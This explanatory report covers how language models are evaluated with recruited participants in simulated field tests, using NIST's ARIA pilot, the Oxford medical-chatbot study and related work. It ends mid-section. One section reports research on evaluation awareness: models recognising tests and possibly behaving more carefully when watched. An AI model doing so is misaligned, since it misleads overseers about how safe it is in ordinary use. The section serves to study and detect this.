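# Testing language models under realistic conditions with diverse crowdsourced participants

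## What a simulated field test of a language model is

In a simulated field test, recruited people use a system on realistic tasks under observation, as a stand-in for ordinary use. Here the system is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply to what a person types. It usually runs inside a chat product with its own hidden instructions and filters. Developers, buyers and public bodies run such tests before or alongside release because much of what they want to know depends on the user as well as the model. People phrase requests badly, overlook wrong answers, and act on some replies while ignoring others. Many of these tests rely on crowdsourced participants, who answer an open online call or belong to a paid panel.

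Simulated field tests draw on several earlier methods. Usability studies, in which a researcher watches a small group try to complete tasks with a product, have been routine in software design since the 1980s. Researchers on spoken dialogue systems adopted the format. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 15 papers and found experiments with 10 to 72 subjects, mostly students or colleagues, nearly all of whom worked through fixed tasks in a fixed order. In crowdtesting, which spread in the late 2000s, companies paid testers in many places to try unfinished software outside the laboratory, on their own devices. In 2023, open comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena began letting visitors put their own questions to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards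 and Technology (NIST) combined recruited testers, set scenarios and trained labellers in a pilot evaluation called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI).

### One session from start to finish

NIST has published the pilot's instructions, questionnaires and labelling rules, so we can follow one tester through a session. Suppose the tester, Dana, is two seasons into a television drama.

Dana joins as a volunteer. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) calls for federal government volunteers in the pilot and reserves payment for later rounds. NIST's Research Protections Office has to approve the study before anyone enrols. In a crowdsourced test, Dana would instead come from a panel and answer a few screening questions to establish whether she belongs to a group the evaluators need.

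NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* tells testers before they start that the test logs their chats anonymously, that they will give demographic details and describe their experience with AI, and that they should behave as they normally would. *CIRCLE*, a framework for evaluating AI in use (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), recommends informed consent and a code of conduct that describes the system's known failures in plain language and explains how to report harm. These measures protect testers but make the test somewhat less realistic, since someone who has just read a list of known failures may well check the answers more carefully than an ordinary user.

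Dana first chats with the application about any topic she likes, to get used to it. Her task is then to find out about a television series without learning "spoilers", the plot details she would rather not know yet. She picks the series and decides what counts as a spoiler. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, explain that the instructions are deliberately brief, so that testers stay within the scenario but approach it in their own way. The task is a proxy scenario, a safe or convenient task that stands in for a risk that evaluators cannot test directly. Here the spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information. An application that withholds spoilers may not withhold private or dangerous information, and the design document leaves the validity of the proxy to be established in each round of testing.

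The conversation has no script. Dana sends as many messages as she wants and stops when she has what she needs. She doesn't know whose application she is talking to, because every application in the pilot runs behind the same screen. The software saves the transcript. Some research platforms record more. *HARP* (Zhu, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also records how long a person takes to write a prompt, what she deletes and where she pauses. These records may reveal hesitation that the transcript doesn't show. But typing habits vary a great deal between people, and Zhu and colleagues intend the records only as a complement to transcripts and surveys. They had not yet collected data for their first study.

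Next, Dana fills in a questionnaire, which NIST (2025) printed in full in its report on the pilot. She rates the information on seven-point scales from inaccurate to accurate and from incomplete to complete. She marks how much she agrees that the application revealed spoilers and that she trusts it. She also estimates how likely she is to watch the series and explains why.

Once Dana has finished, annotators label the transcript of her session. In ARIA the annotators train on examples, pass a quality test and work from reference material that defines what counts as a spoiler. They judge only what is in the dialogue and may not guess at Dana's intentions. An application breaks the rules if it gives away the ending or if it refuses to discuss the theme song. The annotators' labels may differ from Dana's answers, because she may not have seen the later seasons and so may report no spoilers when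 there was one. The evaluation plan treats this gap between what participants were exposed to and what they perceived as a result in itself. Annotators could not always decide whether an application had broken a rule. Across the whole pilot, before NIST calibrated the judgements, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of 964 risk assessments.

### What the session measures, and for whom

Evaluators can tell fairly easily whether a reply contains a spoiler, but much of what they care about is harder to observe. A construct is the abstract quality a test is meant to measure. Evaluators can assess it only through indicators, the observable behaviours they take as signs of it.

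Over-reliance is a good example. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas imagine a high school where a chatbot gives students a grammar quiz. If the chatbot marks a correct answer wrong and the student doesn't object, that is one indicator of over-reliance. A student who questions the mark or checks it against class materials is relying on the tool more reasonably. A single incident is ambiguous because a student may stay silent out of boredom or deference, so evaluators look for a pattern across many answers and students.

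In the same school, the student is a user. A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system, is responsible for it or is affected by it, including the principal who approved the chatbot and the parents who will never open it. A classmate who avoids the chatbot is also a stakeholder, because the teacher now reads her essays next to essays written with its help. A test that records only willing users' conversations can miss these people, so Schwartz and colleagues suggest in *CIRCLE* that evaluators also recruit people who do not use AI.

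### From benchmark to live deployment

A simulated field test is one of several ways to find out how a language model behaves. These methods differ in who acts as the user, who picks the task and what the evaluators end up with.

| Method | Who acts as the user | Who picks the task | What evaluators record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of inputs with a fixed scoring rule | Nobody; a script sends the inputs | The benchmark's designers | The model's answers and a score |
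| User simulator | A language model with instructions to play a human user | The evaluators, through those instructions | A transcript between two models, and scores |
| Laboratory user study | A small group of recruited people under supervision | The researchers, usually as a fixed series | Transcript, task completion, timings, survey answers |
| Red teaming | People who deliberately try to make the system fail | The evaluators name the failure; the tester invents the attack | Transcript, attacks tried, attacks that worked |
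| Simulated field test | Many recruited people, acting as they normally would | The evaluators set the situation; the participant fills in the particulars | Transcript, questionnaire, participant's background, later labels |
| Staged release | A limited group of actual users, which grows in steps | The users | Usage logs, complaints, incident reports |
| Live deployment: use of the released system by its actual users for their own purposes | Everyone who uses it | The users | Usage logs where privacy rules allow, complaints, incident reports |

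Evaluators give up control as they move down the table. In a benchmark, they can ask every model the same questions, but in live deployment the questions, the users and sometimes the model itself change from week to week. Zhu and colleagues describe the same trade-off within studies of people: a static mock-up of a chatbot behaves the same way for every participant but cannot reproduce an open-ended exchange, while a commercial product is authentic but may change during the study.

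User simulators seem to avoid this problem because they can hold conversations for only the cost of computation, but a simulated user may not behave like the person it replaces. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) used human participants to repeat an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had simulated the users, and the two sets of results differed widely. The researchers suspected that their set-up had widened the gap, so its size may not carry over to other tasks.

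Red teaming fits the order least well. Red teamers are real people, but their purpose is not an ordinary user's. In ARIA's spoiler scenario, they try to extract the ending of the series, while testers like Dana try to avoid learning it. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen to someone who was not looking for it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats red teaming as a way to identify failures and field testing as a way to determine their extent in regular use.

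A simulated field test is easier to distinguish from a staged release, because participants in a test take part because someone recruited them, while customers use a released model for their own purposes. In one of ARIA's other scenarios, testers plan a trip. A tester who is given an invented flight connection loses a few minutes, but a customer who believes it may lose a holiday.

### Two meanings of "field testing"

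Writers on AI evaluation use the term "field testing" for two things. In the ARIA evaluation plan, it means regular use by recruits like Dana in "pseudo-real world conditions". *Reality Check*, by Schwartz and colleagues, describes something similar, with hundreds or even thousands of people returning for several sessions in a simulated environment under "semi-controlled conditions".

Others reserve the term for tests in which, as Briggs and colleagues write, "there are no stand-ins for actual users or settings". *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies on robots that run on language models, likewise separates laboratory experiments from field deployments, which take place in real-world environments. By this stricter definition, Dana's session is not a field test. But the definition is hard to keep to. In Briggs and colleagues' own classroom example, students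 and teachers complete tasks that evaluators designed, possibly from home, in 10 to 15 minutes each. They are actual users, but the setting and the task are partly stand-ins.

The distinction matters because recruits and actual users can behave differently. The best direct comparison among these sources is an old study by Ai and colleagues of an automated telephone line that gave out bus times in Pittsburgh. They had 39 recruits from a local university call the line from a laboratory to look up three set trips, and compared the recordings with 200 calls from the public to the same version of the system. By an automatic estimate, the recruits completed their task in 80.7% of calls and the public in 67%, even though one of the set trips required a change of bus that the system did not explicitly handle. The recruits said more per turn, while the public interrupted more and asked for help more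 often. Ai and colleagues suggest that recruits were more patient and tried harder, while real callers may have been standing in the street, worried about missing a bus.

Language models are far more capable than that telephone line, and a participant at home with a laptop is in a more ordinary setting than a student in a laboratory, so the gap is probably smaller today. But the difference in motive remains, because the participant at home, like the student, isn't using the system for a purpose of their own. To keep the two kinds of evidence separate, this report uses "simulated field test" for tests with recruited people, whatever a given author calls them, and "live deployment" for use by actual users with purposes of their own.

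### Ecological validity

These two kinds of evidence differ in ecological validity, the degree to which test conditions resemble the conditions the result is meant to describe. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides ecological validity into content, task and context. In her session, Dana writes the content herself. The task is partly hers, since NIST chose the subject of spoilers and she chose the series. The evaluators set almost all of the context, which includes the screen, the product and her knowledge that someone is logging the chat.

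Context can matter even when the content and task stay the same. Wang and colleagues sent identical benchmark questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the ordinary chat window and the API, the connection software developers use. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model runs behind the chat window, so part of the gap may come from comparing different versions. Even so, if the public will use the chat window, test participants should use it too.

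Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, complain that psychologists often fault experiments for lacking ecological validity without defining the term or explaining how they judged it. Some definitions concern whether a test resembles ordinary life and others whether its results predict what happens there, and a test could satisfy one kind of definition but not the other. Holleman and colleagues want researchers to specify the context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". They also recall an older and more demanding idea from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who held that researchers should state the conditions to which a result should apply, then sample tasks and situations as carefully as they sample people. By that standard, the Pittsburgh experiment sampled both people and situations too narrowly. The bus line served the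 general public on nights and weekends, wherever they were calling from, but the recruits all came from one university and called from a landline in a quiet room.

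## What fixed tests and laboratory studies get wrong about real use

The recruits in Pittsburgh at least chose their own words. In most tests of language models, the evaluators write a clear question, send it to a model that has no record of earlier conversations, and score the one reply. This makes results easy to compare, but it leaves out things that affect how well a model serves the public. The omissions usually make the model look better than it should, though some fixed tests make it look worse.

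### Information that a real user would leave out

Someone who writes a test question knows the answer, so the question tends to contain every fact the answer depends on. A user doesn't know which facts matter, so a person with a terrible headache may not think to mention that it came on suddenly, even though that detail can distinguish bleeding around the brain from a migraine.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford that measured how much difference this makes. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a paid online panel, between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors,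 who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The scenarios described the patient's daily life and medical history as well as the symptoms, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. Three groups consulted a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) through the same chat window. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played the patient.

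| Who gave the answer | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants who consulted a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients who consulted a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a chatbot, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The simulated patients scored higher than the human participants. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was also unrelated to the human participants' success, so it did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

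The loss arose at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of their conversations with participants, depending on the model, which is about 26 percentage points lower than when they were tested alone. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and 7 of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. The models also misread some messages. Two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o in similar words. One said that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. The other left this out, and GPT-4o advised lying down in a dark room.

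The second loss was larger, roughly 34 points, and occurred after a model had already suggested the right condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. A test that scores only the model's reply can't detect this loss.

The scoring may exaggerate the fall from 94.9%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more chances to match. Participants and models each gave a single course of action, and on that measure the fall was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant.

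One criticism of the experiment is that its participants were only pretending to be patients. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Real patients might describe their symptoms better, because they know where it hurts without consulting notes, or worse, because they may be too ill or frightened to type much.

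Google researchers have since studied people with actual symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four questioned the user over several turns. The researchers compared the assistant's list of likely diagnoses with the diagnoses participants reported receiving from their own clinicians, and the four questioning versions were on average about 28% more accurate. So people seem to leave out important details about real illnesses too. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres and colleagues (2025) ran four smaller studies totaling 163 people and found that people with health questions of their own did not always volunteer the details that mattered, or know that they should. But Breda and colleagues scored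 only the assistant's list, not what people decided to do, so their result bears only on the first of the two losses at Oxford.

Another criticism is that the experiment used old models. OpenAI told the New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that it had retired the model in the experiment and that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the Oxford study, replies in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models already had enough medical knowledge and that "the problem was interaction with people". As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with human participants and newer models, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

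The nearest substitute is a small scripted test from July 2026. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that open with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", and reveal the danger later. That patient turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. In 8 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply asked at least three useful questions, which fits OpenAI's account. But in 9 of the 12, the first reply also gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything, and someone who stopped reading after the advice would miss the questions. None of the models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 first replies gave early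 advice. Each combination ran only once, so these counts are rough, and without human participants the test can't show what people would have done next.

A separate trial suggests that the Oxford result does not depend on one set of scenarios. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants judged how urgently a case needed care, then consulted either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks users a series of questions about their symptoms, and judged again. Accuracy did not rise with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after), but it rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada.

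The biostatistician Thomas Lumley (2026) argues in *Medical chatbots* that it is fair to blame a chatbot for lacking facts that nobody gave it. He points out that learning what to ask a non-specialist is an important part of training for doctors, lawyers and plumbers.

Evaluators can look for this problem by comparing the test questions with the answer key. If the first message contains every fact the key relies on, the test measures what the model knows but not whether it would ask for missing facts. Evaluators can then delete the decisive fact and see whether the model asks for it. Hua and colleagues did something similar in a second set of runs, where a simulated patient answered only the questions the model asked.

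### Accounts without a history

Most benchmarks send each question to a model without any user history. A regular user of ChatGPT or Gemini may have months of stored conversations, and the product can add some of this material to the prompt without showing the user. The model then receives a different input than it would in the benchmark, even when the user types the same question.

*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the answers models gave in users' own accounts with the answers they gave through the API. The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Participants logged in to their accounts, pasted in 13 prepared questions and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the questions many times through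 the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

On all nine questions that asked for recommendations, such as films, restaurants or haircuts, the answers varied more across personal accounts than across repeated API calls. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's lists of recommended companies but only 35% of those from personal accounts. For the clothing company Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. This variation may be appropriate, because a recommendation ought to depend on who is asking. Variation is harder to defend on exam questions with one right answer, but on one medical question the personal accounts produced all four possible answers. The researchers had picked exam questions on which the API's answers already varied, so this result does not show how often a user's history changes an ordinary factual answer.

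The two conditions differed in more than memory, because the personal accounts also ran through the chat products, where Wang, Baumann and colleagues found lower accuracy than through the API. Wang, Ho and Koyejo report no comparison with accounts that had memory switched off. They did run a larger test that changed only the API prompt, adding either an old conversation or a short user profile. With ten artificial users and 514 exam questions, scores varied by about as much as the 3.7 points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores were consistently lower with the added material. This suggests that history alone can affect scores, but how much of the original difference it explains is unknown.

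To check whether a test's lack of user history skews its results, evaluators can ask a few of its questions in several long-used accounts, repeating each question several times per account in a new chat each time. If the answers differ more between accounts than between repeats in the same account, the user's history is affecting the task. A blank memory is realistic for some products, such as a help page that visitors use without logging in, and testing those with personal accounts would be misleading.

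### Tests that the model recognises

Test questions are often recognisable because they have tidy wording and fixed answer formats, or describe situations that almost never arise. A model that has learned from large amounts of text about AI may pick up these cues, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves more carefully when it recognises a test will seem safer than it is in ordinary use.

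Individual models showed early signs of this. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts how Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, during a routine test of whether it could find information in a long text, reasoned that someone might be testing it. The paper also describes later work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts of tests of its own values and could often state the tests' exact purpose.

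In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested whether nine leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a later benchmark for the same ability, gives their best results as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carries out tasks with tools. *EvalDetectBench* also notes that a set of questions that brings out the ability in one model may not work on another, and that a model's scores depend partly on which model produced the transcripts. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence that models can recognise tests but a poor basis for ranking them.

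*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal activity instead of asking them questions. The researchers trained a simple classifier on this activity in six models as they processed prompts from tests and from ordinary use. In every model, the classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the activity contains information that distinguishes the prompts, but not that the model uses it, and the classifier may partly be responding to differences in style between the two sets.

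It is much less certain whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* does not address this question because methods for measuring the effect are still immature. Evaluators also cannot rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* cites a 2025 finding that models which do not write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, although they do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

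Conversations with real people might make tests harder for a model to recognise, but there seems to be no direct measurement of this. It is plausible because people make typing errors, change the subject and ask for things that no test designer would think of. However, a participant who copies the scenario into the chat reintroduces the evaluators' wording, and an unlikely scenario is still unlikely when participants describe it in their own words. Evaluators could check their own test by mixing its transcripts with transcripts of ordinary use, removing any standard text, and asking the model to sort them. If the model does little better than guessing, recognition is probably not a serious problem for that test. If it sorts them well, the evaluators still need to find out whether it also behaves differently in tests, for example by making the test prompts more natural and seeing whether the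 results change.

### Single messages and forced choices

A benchmark question usually gets one reply, but real users continue the conversation. In the Oxford transcripts, Bean and colleagues found two cases in which a model answered correctly, then added wrong answers as the participant supplied more detail. In another conversation, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, and the participant steered it back to the right conclusion. A single-turn test would have missed both the errors and the recovery.

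*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) examines how longer conversations can make answers worse, using three sets of medical questions and 15 openly available models as well as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. In the Fitbit study, however, the versions that held a longer interview gave better diagnoses. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the extra turns add useful facts or only put pressure on an answer that was already right. Evaluators therefore need to let some conversations continue and count how many first answers get better or worse, rather than apply a standard discount to single-turn scores.

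Fixed tests often restrict the form of the reply as well, which can make a model look worse than it is. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises people how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on cases written by clinicians, and the feature rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes the interpretation of that figure. The original test required the answer as one of four letters, which left no room for a qualified recommendation. The second paper tested five leading models on 17 scenarios and found that messages in a patient's natural style raised accuracy by 6.4 points. On one case, changing only the answer format could raise a model's accuracy from 0% to 100%.

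Natural conversation did not always improve scores. In a further comparison, free-text replies to natural messages scored slightly worse, and natural messages with a forced choice scored best. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* attributes much of the apparent weakness of the free-text replies to the later step of converting them into one of the four categories. Field tests have the same problem whenever annotators label a transcript. An evaluator who suspects that the format is affecting scores can run a sample of cases in both formats and read the replies that change category.

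### Invented stakes

Participants in a laboratory study usually have nothing at stake. Bean and colleagues at Oxford paid each person £2.25 regardless of what would have happened to their imaginary patient, and they acknowledge that their design leaves out the urgency and stress of a person with life-threatening symptoms. Simulated field tests have the same weakness, as the patient students in Pittsburgh showed, so recruiting people online does not remove it.

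Evaluators often have to choose between a situation that matters to the participant and an answer that is certain. In the Oxford study, doctors had set the right answer to every scenario before the first participant arrived. The participants in Breda and colleagues' study had symptoms of their own and received no payment, but there was no set of correct answers to check against. About 40,000 people enrolled and 13,917 completed a conversation, but only 1,228 of those reported a clinician's diagnosis to compare with the assistant's. Even those diagnoses could be mistaken, out of date or badly remembered.

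Test data sometimes show signs that participants had no real stake in the task. They may copy sentences from the instructions, finish much faster than the decision deserves, or accept the model's first suggestion without questioning it. These signs don't prove indifference, since real users are sometimes careless too. Evaluators can also ask what participants would lose by getting the answer wrong. If they would lose nothing, the test is weak evidence of how carefully people will check the model's advice when they have something at risk.

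### What fixed tests do better

Fixed tests are much easier to repeat than studies with people. The Oxford team collected 600 answers from each model on its own and could collect 600 more under the same conditions. Their work with people took about eight weeks. A technical fault forced them to replace 98 participants, and another 493 people started the study but did not finish. Anyone who repeats the study will recruit different people, who will word their questions differently.

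Lower cost is a related advantage, although payments to participants may be the smaller part of it. The Oxford study paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The tighter limit is often how much one person will do. Wang, Ho and Koyejo asked only 13 questions because people dropped out of longer surveys in their pilot, and they judged it too expensive to run all 514 exam questions through people's own accounts. They could run the whole set ten times through the API.

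This difference in coverage matters most for skills that are rarely needed. Bean and colleagues used ten scenarios about common conditions, which can't show how a model handles an unusual disease, and they warn that their results might not hold for one. A benchmark can include hundreds of rare cases, but a field test in which people bring their own problems might run for months before one comes up.

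Fixed tests also let evaluators change one thing at a time. In the ChatGPT Health test, some versions of a case included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. Hua and colleagues report that this shifted the advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. The uncertainty is wide (3.7 to 36.6), but the shift can be attributed to the friend's or relative's comments. In a field test, few participants might mention a reassuring relative, and those who did would probably differ from the rest in other ways.

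A fixed test can also help explain a poor result with people. The Oxford team had given the scenarios directly to the models, so they knew the models could identify the conditions. This let them look for the failure in the conversations. They also compared their results with the models' scores on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The benchmark was a poor predictor of how people would do, but without it and the direct runs, a reader might have concluded that the models simply needed to learn more medicine.

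## Deciding whose concerns to test and what to measure

The Oxford researchers could see where people went wrong because they scored each participant's decisions as well as the model's knowledge. Evaluators therefore have to settle what counts as success, and for whom, before they write tasks or recruit anyone.

*CIRCLE*, the framework by Schwartz and colleagues, divides this work into six stages, each ending with a document that the next stage builds on.

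| Stage | What evaluators do | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask people in the setting what matters to them, and define it | Context brief |
| Identify | Choose methods, scenarios and kinds of participant | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Run the test with people, often with automated tests alongside | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Score the records and connect the results to the original concerns | Findings synthesis report |
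| Learn | Explain the findings to the people who have to act on them | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Watch how use of the system changes after release | Continuous monitoring plan |

Evaluators choose whose concerns to test and what to measure mainly in the first two stages of CIRCLE. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate the stages with a hypothetical school chatbot, which Briggs and colleagues work out in more detail. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe the facility where organisations would run such tests as still in development, so there is little evidence yet that organisations make better decisions when they follow CIRCLE. The method is also slower and more expensive than an automated test, and Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many teams could not sustain it alone. The early stages are still a useful checklist, because evaluators are unlikely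 to measure a concern that nobody collected at the start.

In a hypothetical example, a city's housing office has a chatbot that advises tenants on who can get a rent support grant, which documents to send, and what to do after a refusal or an eviction notice. Tenants currently get this advice from a web page and a phone line.

### Name the decision

The housing office has to decide whether to release the chatbot to everyone on its public website, release it with restrictions, or keep it back for more work. Stating this decision rules out some measures. The office has only one chatbot, so it needs to know whether that chatbot is good enough. If it were choosing between two, it would need a measure that ranks them correctly, but such a measure may reveal little about how often each one fails.

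People also make decisions as they use the service. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, imagine a rail company that buys a tool to rank job applicants. The company must decide whether to adopt the tool, but its recruiters also decide, for each applicant, whether to accept the ranking, override it or pass the case to someone else. The tool affects people's lives through the recruiters' decisions, so evaluators should observe what recruiters do with each ranking. For the rent chatbot, the equivalent is what the tenant does after closing the chat.

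### List the stakeholders and gather their concerns

Holmes and colleagues want three kinds of people involved: those who shape the decision to adopt the system, those who will use the findings or be affected by them, and those who stand to gain or lose from the choice of criteria. The last group is easy to forget. If the housing office measures only how quickly conversations end, tenants with complicated cases lose out, because a chatbot can score well by giving them short, useless answers.

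The office's list includes its director, its phone advisers, tenants who might use the chatbot and the local tenants' association. It also includes tenants who would never use a chatbot. They depend on the phone line, which may become quieter if the chatbot works or busier if it confuses people.

To gather concerns, evaluators can hold interviews and workshops, run surveys or read existing documents. Holmes and colleagues suggest using a language model to summarise long policies and past records, but they warn that documents rarely reveal informal workarounds, time pressure or staff incentives. In the rent example, a phone adviser might mention that tenants often say the office has "refused" them when it has only asked for a missing payslip. This affects what a realistic test should include, but no policy document contains it. Holmes and colleagues add that office politics can limit what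 people will say, so it makes sense to interview the advisers without their managers.

The office then matches each concern with a construct and with something that evaluators can observe.

| Who raised it | Concern | Construct | What evaluators can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Will tenants do the right thing afterwards? | Correct action | The participant picks the correct next step |
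| Phone adviser | Will people call us anyway to check? | Work shifted to staff | The participant plans to call about a case that doesn't need a call |
| Tenants' association | Will people believe a wrong answer because it looks official? | Over-reliance | The participant follows wrong advice without checking it |
| Tenant with limited English | Will I understand what it tells me? | Comprehension | The participant can explain, in any language, what to send and by when |

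A table like this also shows what the test leaves out. If the last column were blank for the association's concern, the office would know that its test could not address that concern.

### Turn a worry into a yes-or-no criterion

Most of the difficulty lies in moving from the second column to the last. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a procedure for this from political science. Researchers begin with a broad idea that people understand in different ways. They narrow it to an explicit definition, including the signs they would recognise it by, and only then build an instrument, such as a set of instructions for annotators. Finally, they apply the instrument to produce measurements.

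Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose which groups to cover and define "demeaning". They then list recognisable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and count how often each pattern appears in a model's output. Wallach and colleagues want researchers to finish the definition before they build the instrument because people without technical training can argue about a definition. A colleague who reads the list of patterns might notice, for instance, that it leaves out common slurs. Once the same choices are written into scoring rules or software, only specialists can easily question them.

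The classroom case similarly starts with a worry that teachers and students will let the chatbot make judgements they should make themselves. The evaluators call this over-reliance, which Briggs and colleagues define as "offloading cognitive agency to the AI chatbot". That is still too broad to observe, so the evaluators divide it into narrower behaviours, such as seeking the chatbot's approval instead of using one's own judgement. To observe this behaviour, they keep the students' answers to the grammar quiz, the chatbot's feedback and all the messages. They then write questions for scorers, such as whether the student asked the chatbot if any answers were correct. Finally, they reword the question as a statement, "the student inquired via subsequent prompts whether their answers were correct", which a scorer marks yes or no. Evaluators can add up these marks across many classrooms.

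This criterion is easy to apply but hard to interpret. A student who asks may be double-checking an uncertain answer, which Briggs and colleagues consider reasonable, or may have stopped thinking independently, so many yeses at a school could mean either. Elsewhere in the same case, Briggs and colleagues give *not* asking as the behaviour to look for.

The other indicator from the same quiz, that the student doesn't object when the chatbot marks a correct answer wrong, is a better criterion because it points more clearly towards over-reliance. The evaluators also have to count only the students who encountered such an error. If 200 students take the quiz, 40 of them have a correct answer marked wrong, and 30 of those don't object, the rate is 75%. Dividing by all 200 would give a misleadingly low 15%. Schwartz and Waters similarly complain that people who publish figures such as an "11% hallucination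 rate" rarely specify 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions.

The housing office can define over-reliance the same way, as the share of participants who follow the chatbot's advice among those who received wrong advice. The office shows its draft criteria to the tenants' association, which points out that they would miss a tenant who correctly decides to ask for a review of a refusal but thinks there is a month to do it, when the limit is 14 days. The office adds a question about the deadline as a secondary measure.

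### Four ways to score the same conversation

Evaluators can judge a session by checking its outcome or by using the participant's rating, an annotator's label or a language model's label. These measures can give different results for the same conversation. Suppose a participant plays a tenant whose application was refused and who should ask for a review within 14 days. The chatbot sympathises but recommends a new application, which would let the deadline pass. The participant might rate the session highly, although it would fail a check of the outcome.

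| Measure | How it works | Result for this conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Checked outcome | The participant picks a next step, and evaluators compare it with an answer key written by housing advisers | Wrong: the participant would apply again |
| Participant's rating | The participant rates the chatbot's helpfulness from 1 to 7 | 6: it was quick and kind |
| Annotator's label | A trained person reads the transcript and fills in a checklist | Clear and polite, with no error marked |
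| Language model's label | A model reads the transcript and follows written scoring instructions | Resolved, because the tenant thanked the chatbot |

Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs in *GAUGE*, a study of AI customer-service agents that can change orders and bookings. A language model played the customers. After each conversation, mainly automatic checks, such as inspecting the booking records, established whether the agent had done what the customer needed. Three annotators who did not know the outcome rated 150 of the transcripts for satisfaction.

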